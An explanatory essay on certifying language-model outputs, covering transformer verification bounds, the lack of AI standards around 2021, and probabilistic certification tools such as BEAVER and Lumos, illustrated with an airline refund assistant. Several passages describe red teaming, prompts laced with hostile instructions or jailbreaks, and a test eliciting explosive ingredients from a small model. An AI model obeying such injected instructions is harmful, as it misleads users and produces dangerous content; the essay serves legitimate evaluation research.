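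Even for a classifier, the proof covers only particular texts and those close to them. Jia and colleagues could certify 74.2 per cent of their 1,000 test reviews, but applying that figure to new reviews is statistical estimation, with the usual limits of a sample. They could also run the verifier on a new review in a few thousandths of a second, but a successful check would establish only that the label was stable, not that it was correct.

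The missing definition was a harder problem. In ordinary software, the refund rule could be a function that takes the fare type and the hours since booking and returns the refund amount. With three fare types and whole hours up to a year, there are about 26,000 cases. The correct amount is defined for each one, so a computer could check them all in an instant.

Doing the same for the assistant would require a formal rule that determines which refund any text promises, including vague answers that human readers disagree about. "True" is harder to define because it applies to every subject, and "harmless" depends on who is reading and what they intend to do. A proof that used a classifier in place of a formal definition would show only that the outputs satisfy the classifier.

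Jia and colleagues met a small version of this problem when defining "similar word". They considered making their network treat all similar words as identical, but similarity spreads from one word to the next, and 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary fell into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They instead gave each word its own list of similar words. This works for film reviews, but a proof based on it covers only the replacements on the list, and a passenger who rephrases a question will usually add, drop and reorder words as well.

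Unlimited computing power would remove the obstacle of scale and the computational part of the second obstacle. GPT-3 can read only a limited number of tokens, and a product can cap the length of its replies, so the number of prompts and answers is finite. An unlimited computer could calculate the probability of every answer to every prompt. But to calculate an exact failure rate, somebody would still have to define which answers were wrong, and the airline would have to state how often passengers send each prompt.

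### Progress in bounding transformers

Since 2021, most progress has come from tighter approximations of attention. Earlier verifiers split softmax into simpler steps and bounded each separately, so the errors accumulated. Zhang and colleagues bounded softmax in one step and obtained certified radii up to 3.24 times larger than those of Shi and colleagues' fast method, in similar running time. They tested models with up to 12 layers, but the certified radius still fell sharply with depth. For their widest models, trained on film-review sentences, it averaged 0.233 at three layers, 0.070 at six and 0.011 at 12.

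In 2026, two groups used the same idea to improve the bounds on multiplication. The lower bound 2*x* + *y* − 2 in the earlier example is exact at one corner of the region and poor at the opposite corner. Another valid lower bound, 4*x* + 3*y* − 12, has the reverse pattern. Any weighted average of the two is also valid, so a verifier can adjust the weights for each multiplication until it finds a bound that proves the property.

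Huang and colleagues tried this on models with up to three layers, the same sizes that Shi and colleagues had used six years earlier. On three-layer models for Yelp reviews, the average radius rose by about 9 per cent, from 0.130 to 0.142. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tested models with up to six layers, as well as TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT. For the six-layer models, their best method certified radii up to 3.6 times larger than Shi and colleagues' method did. It took an average of 974 seconds for each film-review task, compared with 11 seconds for Shi and colleagues' method.

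Liu and colleagues' ten models were all classifiers, and each of the 1,400 tasks involved a change to a single word. The researchers describe the verification of transformers as still "at a very early stage". They also acknowledge that the region around a word's vector may contain few other meaningful words, so a larger certified radius may not rule out any change that a passenger could make.

Other researchers have worked on models closer to GPT-3's design. BERT is an encoder, which reads a whole text at once, whereas GPT-3 is a decoder, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) extends verification to a one-layer decoder and to inserted, deleted and swapped words, which earlier transformer verifiers did not cover.

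Two papers from late 2026 show that the old difficulty remains even in very small networks. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to pass bounds one layer at a time through an artificial four-layer transformer with only eight numbers per token. The bounds collapsed in every test involving more than one layer. An alternative that approximates all the earlier layers in one step recovered every case, but it estimates its own error from 30 sampled points. The error could be larger between those points, so the result is not strictly a sound bound.

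*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) describes a problem with text length instead of depth. The tests used recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one token at a time, and changed a single token at various distances from the end. When the token was 16 steps back, the radius that intervals could certify was at most about a ten-thousandth of its value for the nearest token. At 128 steps or more, the method certified nothing for any document. The refund pages that the airline's assistant consults would be thousands of tokens long.

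The largest model in these studies for which anyone calculated bounds through every layer is Zhang and colleagues' widest 12-layer model. Those layers have roughly 14 million weights, and GPT-3 has about 12,000 times as many. Wadhwa and colleagues, among others, have therefore turned to proofs about the probabilities of a model's outputs.

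## Why was there no accepted standard to certify against in 2021?

Even with good test results, the airline could not have got its GPT-3 assistant certified in 2021, because a certifier needs a published standard and no accepted one covered such a product. Regulators, standards bodies and universities had begun to write guidance on machine learning, but most of it concerned systems with a well-defined task, such as detecting pedestrians, whereas GPT-3 had no such task until a customer gave it one.

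### A capable machine without a specification

Yoav Hollander described this problem in his July 2020 Foretellix post. Engineers normally write a specification and then build a machine to meet it. With GPT-3, they received the machine first and had to experiment to find out what it was good for. Hollander thought the experiments people were posting online sounded more like "observing wildlife" than building safety-critical systems.

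Hollander expected models like GPT-3 to change how engineers divide their time. In chip design, where mistakes are very expensive, verification takes more than half of the engineering effort. The share is much lower for a typical website. He predicted that verification would take well above half of the effort for safety-critical products built on such models, because the models would reduce design work but not verification work.

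Suppose an airline needs 60 days to program a conventional refund assistant and 40 days to verify it, so verification takes 40 per cent of the effort. If GPT-3 cuts the programming to 10 days and verification still takes 40, verification's share rises to 80 per cent. A manager who kept to the old ratio would allow less than seven days for verification.

Hollander did not think that machine learning could do all of this work, because regulators would insist on requirements written by people. He had the most hope for running many scenarios and tracking which situations the tests had covered. He suspected that formal verification would be less useful than many people hoped, and so far he has been right. Six years later, the transformers for which researchers can calculate bounds through every layer are still far smaller than GPT-3.

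His forecast about safety-critical uses is harder to judge. He did not expect any very soon, but said he would be surprised if none appeared within three to ten years (between mid-2023 and mid-2030). OpenAI's rules have since moved toward allowing them. In 2020 the company did not support medical diagnosis. Its October 2025 policies prohibited automated high-stakes medical decisions only when no person reviewed them. The rules therefore let a customer build a product that advises a doctor on a life-or-death decision, but they don't show how many customers have done so.

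One reader of Hollander's post doubted that anyone could fully specify such products. The reader's company sold software that removes background noise from calls. One customer, the conductor of a symphony orchestra, complained that it did not remove mouse clicks, but forty-two other people thought the clicks sounded fine.

### Guidance for systems with a defined task

Makers of self-driving vehicles had a standard two months before OpenAI opened its API. UL, an American safety organisation, published the *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), known as UL 4600. It requires makers to write a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the product is acceptably safe to deploy. The framework is meant for autonomous systems in general, but its detailed checklists are for cars and light cargo vehicles.

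An assessor checks that the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. UL sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass mark for safety, so the maker has to propose and defend both.

The safety case depends on an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to work. The third edition, from UL (2023), explains how a maker might exclude snow. The maker still has to show that a vehicle caught in unexpected snow can stop in its lane, and that this will happen rarely enough to be acceptable. An airline could similarly limit its assistant to refunds and show what it does when a passenger asks about something else. OpenAI could not do this for GPT-3 as a whole, because it sold the model for virtually any task in English.

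Aviation guidance was narrower still. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* in December 2021, eight months after opening a consultation on it. The guidance covers only systems that assist people, not those that share decisions with them or act more autonomously. The model must have learned from examples with known answers and must not change after approval. Applicants must list the system's users, the tasks they will perform with it and its operational design domain. The examples include a system that uses images to guide a landing and another that predicts how fast an aircraft will climb or descend.

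GPT-3 did not fit this description, because it had learned to predict the next token in ordinary text rather than to give answers that somebody had marked as correct, and because OpenAI kept upgrading its technology. EASA did not consider its guidance definitive even for the narrow systems it covered, and it expected to restrict machine learning in the most critical functions. EASA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* adds that existing certification specifications did not adequately cover the need to explain a model's results, so the agency had to write a special condition.

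*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), sets out a method for building a safety case as developers train a model. In its example, a self-driving car 50 metres from a crossing must identify any pedestrians on or near the crossing. Developers turn this into a requirement for the model, which draws a box around each pedestrian in an image. The box must be no more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. The developers then choose data, train the model and verify it against that requirement.

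The airline can't measure a paragraph about refunds the way a computer can measure a box, but its clerks could judge whether the paragraph is correct. The York method also covers the choice of training data and the training itself, which is a bigger obstacle because OpenAI had finished both before the airline became a customer. Hawkins and colleagues wrote mainly for models that sort inputs into categories, though they thought parts of their guidance might help with other types of model. They also left the acceptable level of risk to experts in each industry.

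The publication closest to an international standard was ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021). It defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance under any circumstances. Testers first decide how robust the system must be and how to measure it, then plan and run the tests. Its performance measures are mainly for classification and interpolation (estimating values between known ones).

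The ISO/IEC document is a technical report that gives background on existing methods, so it contains no pass mark that a certifier could apply. It also describes the robustness of neural networks as an open area of research.

### A draft law and a national roadmap

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) was the first draft of the EU's AI Act. It would have made providers of "high-risk" systems meet rules on data quality, accuracy, robustness and human oversight, and pass a conformity assessment before selling the system. The Commission left the technical details to future standards. For chatbots that were not high-risk, it proposed only that users should know they were dealing with a machine. An airline's refund assistant would probably have been in this group, so the airline would have had to tell customers it was using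 AI but not show that the answers were correct.

The draft also assumed that a system had a particular purpose. The Council of the European Union's working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) reproduces the Commission's definitions. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider specifies, including the context and conditions, and its "performance" is its ability to achieve that purpose.

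GPT-3 did not fit these definitions because OpenAI had not built it for one purpose. The Council of the European Union's November 2021 compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), would have treated general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose. Selling or using one would not have triggered any of the Act's requirements. Under the two texts together, a model like GPT-3 would have had no legally defined performance to assess.

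*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), did not assume a bounded task, but it described the market for checking AI rather than setting requirements for a product. CDEI called that market fragmented and "nascent". Firms were already selling AI audits without commonly accepted standards, and CDEI considered these audits closer to advice because the results depended heavily on the auditor's judgement.

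For a bicycle helmet, a measurement standard specifies how to measure the jolt to a dummy head inside it, and a performance standard sets the largest jolt allowed. CDEI expected performance standards for AI to come only after people had agreed on what to measure and how, which they were still discussing. It also doubted that any one threshold could apply everywhere, since an error rate that is tolerable in one use may be dangerous in another.

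CDEI therefore recommended starting with standards for measurement and for how organisations manage AI. Early sustainability certificates had similarly covered farming practices, which are easier to observe than their environmental effects. ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, was still a draft. CDEI warned that until suitable standards existed, a certificate based only on someone's judgement could create false confidence. It expected Britain to have a flourishing assurance industry within five years, by December 2026, according to Innovation News Network's *CDEI publishes roadmap to world-leading AI assurance ecosystem*.

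### Claims that outsiders could check

Some OpenAI researchers had written about the lack of methods before the company sold access to GPT-3. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed ways for AI developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can support or undermine. Two of the five lead authors worked at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that airline passengers rely on the technologies, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, rather than on the manufacturer's publicity, and AI developers had nothing as strong.

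Brundage and colleagues proposed that independent third parties audit AI systems. A developer could give an auditor confidential access to its system, and the auditor could confirm or reject the developer's claims without revealing trade secrets. They also recommended red teaming, rewards for people who report flaws, and better sharing of information about failures. But they acknowledged that nobody had yet established techniques or best practices for such audits, and they suggested a task force to study how to conduct them and who should pay.

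### Why the standard was missing

The lack of a specification best explains why nobody could certify GPT-3 itself. UL, EASA and Hawkins and colleagues all required developers to define what a system was for and where it would operate. The Council's compromise text is particularly strong evidence because it addressed general-purpose systems directly and identified no purpose to which the requirements could apply.

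This explanation is much weaker for the airline's assistant, which had a narrow task. The airline could have written down the refund rules, had clerks judge the answers and counted the errors. But there was no agreed way to do this or agreed limit on the failure rate, and in 2021 few buyers or regulators were demanding either.

Several facts suggest that demand for certification was weak. Businesses launched hundreds of applications built on GPT-3 even though no certificate was available. The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found that early demand for AI assurance came mainly from companies worried about their reputations. Many organisations did not know which risks to check or who was responsible for checking them, and some could commission an assessment mainly to look good. The most detailed guidance came from fields where failures can kill people, such as driving and aviation.

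Stronger demand would not have produced a standard quickly, though. Aircraft makers need a regulator's approval, so they had a strong reason to want clear rules for machine learning. But at the end of 2021, the European regulator, EASA, still had only preliminary guidance for them.

The technology was also very new. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for only 18 months when CDEI published its roadmap, and international standards depend on consensus among many experts and countries. But newness can't be the whole explanation, because statistical methods for estimating a failure rate were decades old. Companies had also used neural networks to classify images for years, and ISO/IEC still considered the networks' robustness an open research question.

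Frequent changes to the models would have quickly outdated any certificate, but this was a smaller obstacle because regulators already had ways of dealing with change. EASA accepted only models that stayed fixed after approval. In the draft AI Act, the Commission defined a "substantial modification" as a change that affects a system's compliance or its intended purpose. OpenAI could have kept a certified version available while it improved a newer one.

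Outsiders' lack of access hindered independent testing more than it hindered standards. OpenAI refused to give Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague had to run their 157 tests. Marcus and Davis (2020) called this lack of openness a serious breach of scientific ethics and wrote that it had limited them to a small sample, so they might have missed more serious problems. CDEI expected companies to resist outside audits for fear of losing trade secrets.

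A tester can measure how often a model gives wrong answers by sending it prompts, without access to its weights, and customers such as Nabla could do this. Most formal proofs required the weights, but they would have failed on GPT-3 even with them.

There is little evidence that commercial haste caused the lack of a standard. Brundage and colleagues warned that competition creates pressure to cut corners, but this was a general concern, not a finding about GPT-3. OpenAI sold a model that its staff had at first regarded as a research artifact, but it also limited access and reviewed applications. A company that waited longer would still have had no standard to meet, although it could have used the time to measure and publish failure rates for a few common uses.

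### Whether review and red teaming were enough

OpenAI's defenders can argue that the company did not need a standard for the low-stakes uses it allowed. CDEI thought a medical device with an AI component would require far stricter assurance than a chatbot that recommends content in a media app. The European Commission wanted heavy duties only where the risks were high. Brundage and colleagues favoured audits but accepted that the benefits of audits had to justify their cost.

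A developer's experiment shows why this argument is reasonable. Willison (2020) quotes Max Woolf, who estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tweets he had generated were funny enough to use, compared with 5 to 10 per cent for GPT-2. Woolf concluded that a failure rate of 60 to 70 per cent was "patently unsuitable for a production application". That is true of a product that publishes every tweet automatically, but Woolf was choosing the best ones himself, and a bad joke that he deleted harmed nobody. Requiring thousands of checked outputs and a certificate for a tool used this way would be wasteful.

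For such uses, staged release, the production review and red teaming were sensible precautions, but they did not measure how often a system would fail. Suppose a red team finds 12 questions that make the airline's assistant misstate the refund rules, and the engineers fix all 12. The assistant has probably improved. But the team chose questions that seemed likely to cause trouble, so its results do not show how often ordinary passengers would get a wrong answer. They also do not show how many other faults remain. Brundage and colleagues also noted that best practices for red teaming AI were at an early stage, and that a red team makes a company more trustworthy only if the team's methods work.

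The airline could truthfully have told passengers that it had reviewed its assistant and searched for failures. That work would not have shown that the assistant would misstate the rules in at most 1 conversation in 1,000. The airline's clerks could have tested that limit in 2021 by checking about 3,000 random conversations, but a certifier would still have had no published standard for deciding whether 1 in 1,000 was good enough.

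## What can now be proved about a language model's outputs?

Researchers can now prove limits on how likely a language model is to answer a particular prompt acceptably, even for a model with 70 billion weights. The proofs work best for answers of a few words, and they require access to the model's token probabilities. Claims about a large population of prompts still rely on statistics from a sample, so they have a small chance of being wrong.

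### A probability for each prompt

The verifiers built for text classifiers tried to show that every input in a region would get the same label. The equivalent guarantee for a model that generates text would be that every possible output is acceptable, which is almost never true because nearly any text has some chance of appearing. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly describes checking every input as futile, because among so many prompts a few will always produce a biased response. The paper instead estimates how probable such a response is.

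For a single prompt, the probability of an acceptable answer is the total probability of all the answers the oracle accepts. This total is hard to compute because there are far too many answers to list.

Proving a property for a single prompt avoids the widening ranges that made bound propagation fail. With the prompt fixed, a program can run the model and read off its probabilities instead of analysing its layers. A deeper model therefore makes each run slower but doesn't make the result less precise.

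### Following the likeliest answers first

Wadhwa and colleagues built BEAVER, a program that calculates sound bounds on this probability. It treats the possible answers as a tree. The root is an empty answer, each branch adds one token, and an answer is complete when the model produces the token that means "stop".

BEAVER repeatedly picks the most probable text it has not yet processed. If the text is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token and adds those continuations to the tree. If the text is a complete answer, BEAVER applies the oracle to it.

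Suppose a passenger writes, "I booked your cheapest fare last week. Can I get the whole fare back?" The correct answer is no, because the airline would refund only the airport taxes. With each word treated as one token, the search might go like this:

| Step | Most probable text left | What BEAVER does | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty answer (1.00) | Runs the model: "No" 0.80, "Yes" 0.15, "Maybe" 0.05 | 0 | 1.00 |
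| 2 | "No", unfinished (0.80) | Runs the model: stops there 0.70, adds a comma 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | "No", complete (0.70) | Oracle accepts it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 4 | "Yes", unfinished (0.15) | Runs the model: always stops there | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 5 | "Yes", complete (0.15) | Oracle rejects it | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The lower bound is the total probability of the answers that the oracle has accepted. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those it has rejected. The remaining 0.15 is the probability of answers that begin "No," or "Maybe", which could still be right or wrong. For example, the model might continue "No, only the airport taxes", which is right, or "No, you get nothing", which is wrong.

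If the airline requires a 90 per cent chance of an acceptable answer, BEAVER can stop here, because the chance would be only 85 per cent even if every unresolved answer were acceptable. The model certainly misses the requirement on this prompt, so the conclusion needs no confidence level.

The bounds are sound because the probabilities of a text's continuations always add up to the probability of that text. Every possible answer is either already in the tree or below exactly one unfinished branch, and BEAVER counts all of that branch's probability as unresolved. More searching can narrow the interval but never move it outside its earlier limits, so a tester can stop at any time.

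The tester also sets a tolerance, such as 0.001, and BEAVER stops when no unresolved text is more probable than that. This limits the search because the probabilities of different texts of the same length cannot add up to more than 1, so fewer than 1,000 of them can each have a probability above 0.001. For answers of up to 32 tokens, BEAVER has to extend fewer than 32,000 texts, however large the model's vocabulary. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no program that builds the tree one run at a time can reach the same tolerance in fewer runs.

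The improbable texts can still have a large combined probability. If the search ends with 400 unfinished answers, each with a probability of 0.0005, a fifth of the total probability is unresolved.

### Results for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. They used 300 prompts per task, each containing instructions designed to make the model misbehave.

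In the privacy task, the prompt contained five people's email addresses and a request for a sixth. The addresses came from the published emails of Enron, a collapsed energy company, and the oracle rejected any answer that contained one of 3,294 Enron addresses. In the code task, the model continued a program from a point where the original line was insecure, and the oracle checked for known insecure patterns. In the toxicity task, the model completed a provocative sentence, and a classifier checked whether the completion was toxic. Answers were limited to 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the other two.

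The researchers called a prompt "risky" if the chance of an acceptable answer was certainly below 90 per cent and "safe" if it was certainly at least 90 per cent. The table gives the numbers of risky, safe and undecided prompts, in that order:

| Model | Privacy | Code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
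| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER settled nearly every privacy prompt, because email addresses are short and the model usually assigns substantial probability to only a few of them. It left almost half of the code prompts undecided.

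Checking a code or toxicity prompt took about two minutes, and checking a privacy prompt took 3.5 seconds. The researchers checked 32 prompts at once, so each set of 300 took under 25 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, or on two processors for the largest model.

The researchers compared BEAVER with a program that samples complete answers at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. With the same maximum number of runs, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on toxicity and 1.2 times as many on code. On privacy, the two certified almost the same number, but random sampling needed 13 times as many runs.

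The factor of 7.6 compares BEAVER with a rival program that also had to produce bounds that are never wrong, not with ordinary testing. Drawing the same answer twice did not improve the rival's bounds, whereas a statistician would count both draws. If a model gave a toxic answer at most 10 per cent of the time, the chance of getting five or more in ten tries would be at most about 1 in 600. Ten answers of 32 tokens take at most 320 runs of the model, while BEAVER averaged 538 per toxicity prompt. For prompts on which a model fails often, a tester who can accept a small chance of error may not need BEAVER.

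"Safe" is also a weak standard here, since it allows one unacceptable answer in ten. The airline wants at most one in 1,000, which is much harder to prove. To save time, BEAVER skipped the least likely next tokens and counted their probability as unresolved. This alone left an average of 0.15 per cent of the probability unresolved on privacy, 1.8 per cent on toxicity and 2.4 per cent on code, all above the airline's limit of 0.1 per cent.

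A tester can search further, but the number of runs rises quickly. On the code task, lowering the tolerance for Qwen3-4B from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average number of runs per prompt from about 220 to 6,100 and reduced the number of undecided prompts from 176 to 99. Even then, an average of 15 per cent of the probability was unresolved. Proving that a model exceeds the airline's limit is easier, because BEAVER only has to find wrong answers whose probabilities add up to more than 0.1 per cent.

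### Proving that harm is possible

Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree but look only for harmful answers. They first average the model's internal numbers over 64 harmful responses to a prompt, and separately over 64 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that tends to be associated with harm. Their program then extends the texts that are probable and whose internal numbers lean in that direction, and adds the probability of each harmful text it finds to a running total.

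The total is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm. If the direction is a poor guide, the program will find less, but the probability of anything it finds is still known. The method gives no upper bound, so it can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

The lower bound is useful for failures that random testing would miss. In one experiment, researchers asked a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens produced no harmful answer, so the usual confidence bound showed only that the probability of one was below about 5 per cent. With the same budget, the new search proved that the probability was at least 1 in 2.4 million. This would show that a vendor was wrong to promise that the model would "never" give such an answer, but a buyer would learn little about the failure rate, which could lie anywhere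 between the two figures.

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts from each of two tasks. Their version certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did for both models. On toxicity with Gemma-3-12B, it certified 20 and BEAVER certified 47. This setup favours BEAVER, because the test was whether a model fails more than 10 per cent of the time, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer events.

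A more basic problem for the airline is that the method assumes a harmful answer stays harmful whatever is added later. This is reasonable for dangerous instructions, but "You'll get a full refund" may be wrong on its own and right once the model adds "if you booked within the last 24 hours". The current version of BEAVER can handle such cases because it applies the oracle to the complete answer.

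### From one prompt to a population

A bound for one prompt does not apply to other prompts. To cover many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw a random sample from a defined population, run BEAVER on each sampled prompt, and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of the population that BEAVER would certify as risky. For Llama-3.3-70B on the code task, BEAVER certified 155 of 300 prompts as risky, so with 95 per cent confidence the share is between 46 and 57 per cent.

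That percentage is the share of prompts that are risky, which differs from the share of answers that fail. Each risky prompt leads to an unacceptable answer more than 10 per cent of the time. If at least 46 per cent of prompts are risky, the overall failure rate must be above 4.6 per cent, but it could be far higher. The airline would need to know which of the two a certificate gives.

A tester can also produce a simpler kind of certificate, without a proof for each prompt, by drawing prompts at random, collecting one answer to each and counting the acceptable ones. The arithmetic is the same as for the airline's 3,000 conversations. Researchers have added a way to define a very large population of prompts precisely enough for a computer to sample from it.

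In *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024) argued that ordinary test sets contain only a tiny fraction of the questions a model might receive. They used knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. In a medical graph, for example, a drug may have a "treats" link to one disease and a "contraindicated" link to another, meaning that patients with the second disease must not take it. A program can pick a drug and two such diseases at random and ask the model which drug treats the first disease but is unsafe for people with the second. The program puts the relevant information into the prompt and takes the right answer from the graph.

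*Quantitative Certification of Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, an early version of this work, found that larger models understood such material better. The latest version, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026), added the kinds of noise that prompts naturally contain and found weaknesses that nobody had reported before.

An airline could build a similar small graph from its fares, deadlines and refund amounts and use it to generate a practically unlimited supply of questions with known answers. A clerk would have to check the graph once instead of writing an answer for every question.

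Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to bias in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*. They compared a model's responses to prompts that differ only in a detail such as a person's gender. In one pair, the model had to complete a passage about a male engineer and one about a female engineer. A classifier then checked whether the two responses portrayed the person similarly.

Chaudhary and colleagues put the same random text in front of both prompts in a pair. They tried strings of random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (instructions that get round a model's safety training), and slightly altered jailbreaks. The certificate bounds the probability of an unbiased result when the text comes from one of these sources. Few ordinary customers type jailbreaks, so the bounds measure how well the model resists a certain kind of attack rather than how often it would treat an employer's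 applicants unfairly.

### Lumos, a language for writing specifications

Each of these certificates needed its own program, and a small mistake in such a program can make the statistics invalid. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, introduced a programming language for writing the specification and running the test together. A Lumos program for the airline would do the following:

1. State the confidence level, the number of tests and the statistical method.
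2. Pick a fare type, a time since booking and a reason for cancelling from the airline's graph, with whatever probabilities the airline chooses.
3. Put these details into a template to make a question.
4. Send the question to the assistant and pass the reply to an oracle.
5. Record whether the reply is acceptable.

Lumos repeats the last four steps from a fresh start for each test, then calculates the bounds. It can also handle conversations. One program links related questions in a graph and follows a random path through it to produce a three-turn conversation. The test succeeds only if all three replies are acceptable. In another version, the next question depends on whether the model refused the previous one.

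The language cannot guarantee that the tests are independent if the outside tools it calls are not, so Chaudhary and colleagues require that each tool keep no memory of earlier tests and behave the same way throughout. A language model used as an oracle needs a new session for each test. If the vendor updates that model during testing, the certificate is invalid.

A specification in this form is also easier to inspect. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the same specifications in Lumos and in Python, a general-purpose language, and the Lumos versions were half as long. The model got all of them right, although the researchers had to reword their descriptions up to three times. An outside auditor could check which fares such a program covers and how often it picks each one, though an airline's lawyer would still have trouble reading it.

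Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two models that answer questions about pictures of simulated roads. One test asked whether a right turn was possible, and the correct answer was always yes. Using 200 pictures for each kind of weather, they certified with 95 per cent confidence that Qwen2-VL would answer correctly between 78 and 88 per cent of the time in clear weather, but only 3 to 10 per cent in heavy rain.

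They describe this as a critical safety failure, and it does show that the model is unreliable in rain. But a car that wrongly declines to turn is less dangerous than one that turns into an obstacle, and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent. The braking test is more worrying. The question was whether the car needed to stop, and some pictures showed a barrier ahead. In clear weather, the other model, Llava, was right only 19 to 30 per cent of the time, worse than tossing a coin. One of its answers was to drive on towards a plainly visible barrier. Both certificates are statistically valid, but a reader has to look at the questions to see which matters more.

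*Lumos* reports that major companies have adopted this kind of statistical certification to evaluate their models, but it cites only Amazon's 2025 technical report on its Nova 2 models. A centre that Amazon runs with the University of Illinois helped to fund Lumos, and Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues included Amazon employees. This is reasonable evidence that one large developer is interested in the method, but not that the method is common practice. Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois is an author of the BEAVER, Lumos, comprehension and bias papers, so much of the evidence comes from one research group.

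### What the guarantees depend on

Even a sound bound can mislead if its oracle misclassifies replies. In the privacy test, a match does not show whether the model memorized someone's address or guessed it from the other five. In one of Nazeri and colleagues' experiments, the oracle was a list of three software tools that can be used to break into a Wi-Fi network. It counted a reply as harmful even if the reply warned that hacking is illegal before naming one of the tools as useful for "network-related tasks". Others might consider such a reply acceptable, and the proof cannot determine which judgment is right.

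BEAVER also needs an automatic oracle that always gives the same verdict on the same text. In the toxicity test, its tree contained an average of 3,400 texts per prompt, and it ran the classifier on each. The airline's clerks could not check that many texts, so an automated judge would have to decide whether an answer misstates the refund rules. If the judge got an answer wrong, BEAVER would count it in the wrong total, and the bounds would not widen to reflect the error.

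Length is the main obstacle to using BEAVER on ordinary replies. If a model gives each token in its most likely answer a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole text falls below 0.001 after 66 tokens. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would stop before finishing this answer, and an explanation of the refund rules could easily be longer. The problem is worse when a reply can be worded in many ways. For this reason, Wadhwa and colleagues could rarely certify a model's refusal of a toxic request as safe. They also counted an answer as complete when it reached the length limit, so the bounds do not cover anything the model would have written after that.

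Reasoning models complicate this further because they write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and calculated bounds only for the answer that followed each chain. The guarantee is therefore proved for the answer after each sampled chain, but only estimated statistically across all the chains the model could write. The experiment also showed that reading the reasoning is a poor substitute for checking the answer. With one model, 49 per cent of the chains whose draft code passed the security check led to an answer that was certified as risky. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line.

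Sampling settings can greatly change the result. BEAVER's bounds apply to sampling at temperature 1, with no restriction on which tokens the model may draw. Chaudhary and colleagues ran BEAVER from a Lumos program on ten sets of privacy prompts and found that Qwen3-4B had, on average, at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing an address. When they drew one answer per prompt at the model's default settings, they certified that it would reveal one 1 to 6 per cent of the time. Both figures are valid, but the second is more relevant to a company that uses the default settings.

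A smaller problem is that the computed probabilities can vary. The Thinking Machines experiment showed that a server's rounding can depend on how many requests it is handling. Wadhwa and colleagues noticed slight differences between runs and list them among the reasons two of their experiments disagreed on one or two prompts per category. The proof takes the computed probabilities as given, so a tester who wants identical bounds every time would also need to control the arithmetic.

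BEAVER needs the probability of every possible next token, so it works for open-weight models and for developers checking their own models, but not for customers who use a model through an ordinary API. Those customers can still produce statistical certificates, which need only the model's answers.

Finally, the tester chooses the population of prompts. In the code task, Wadhwa and colleagues combined each of 32 requests with 128 sets of hostile instructions, making 4,096 prompts. Their certificate covers those prompts, weighted equally, so it does not measure how often programmers receive insecure code.

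### What the airline could certify

If the airline ran an open-weight model, it could ask for very short answers, such as "full refund", "airport taxes only" or "ask a clerk". It could then write one prompt for each of the about 26,000 combinations of fare type and hours since booking. At the speed Wadhwa and colleagues recorded for email addresses, BEAVER would check them all in about three hours. The airline would probably need a finer search to reach its limit of 1 in 1,000.

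A successful proof would give the airline a limit on failures that holds for any mix of these prompts, which testing cannot do. If the chance of a wrong answer is at most 1 in 1,000 for every one of them, the overall failure rate is also at most 1 in 1,000, even if a storm changes which questions passengers ask most.

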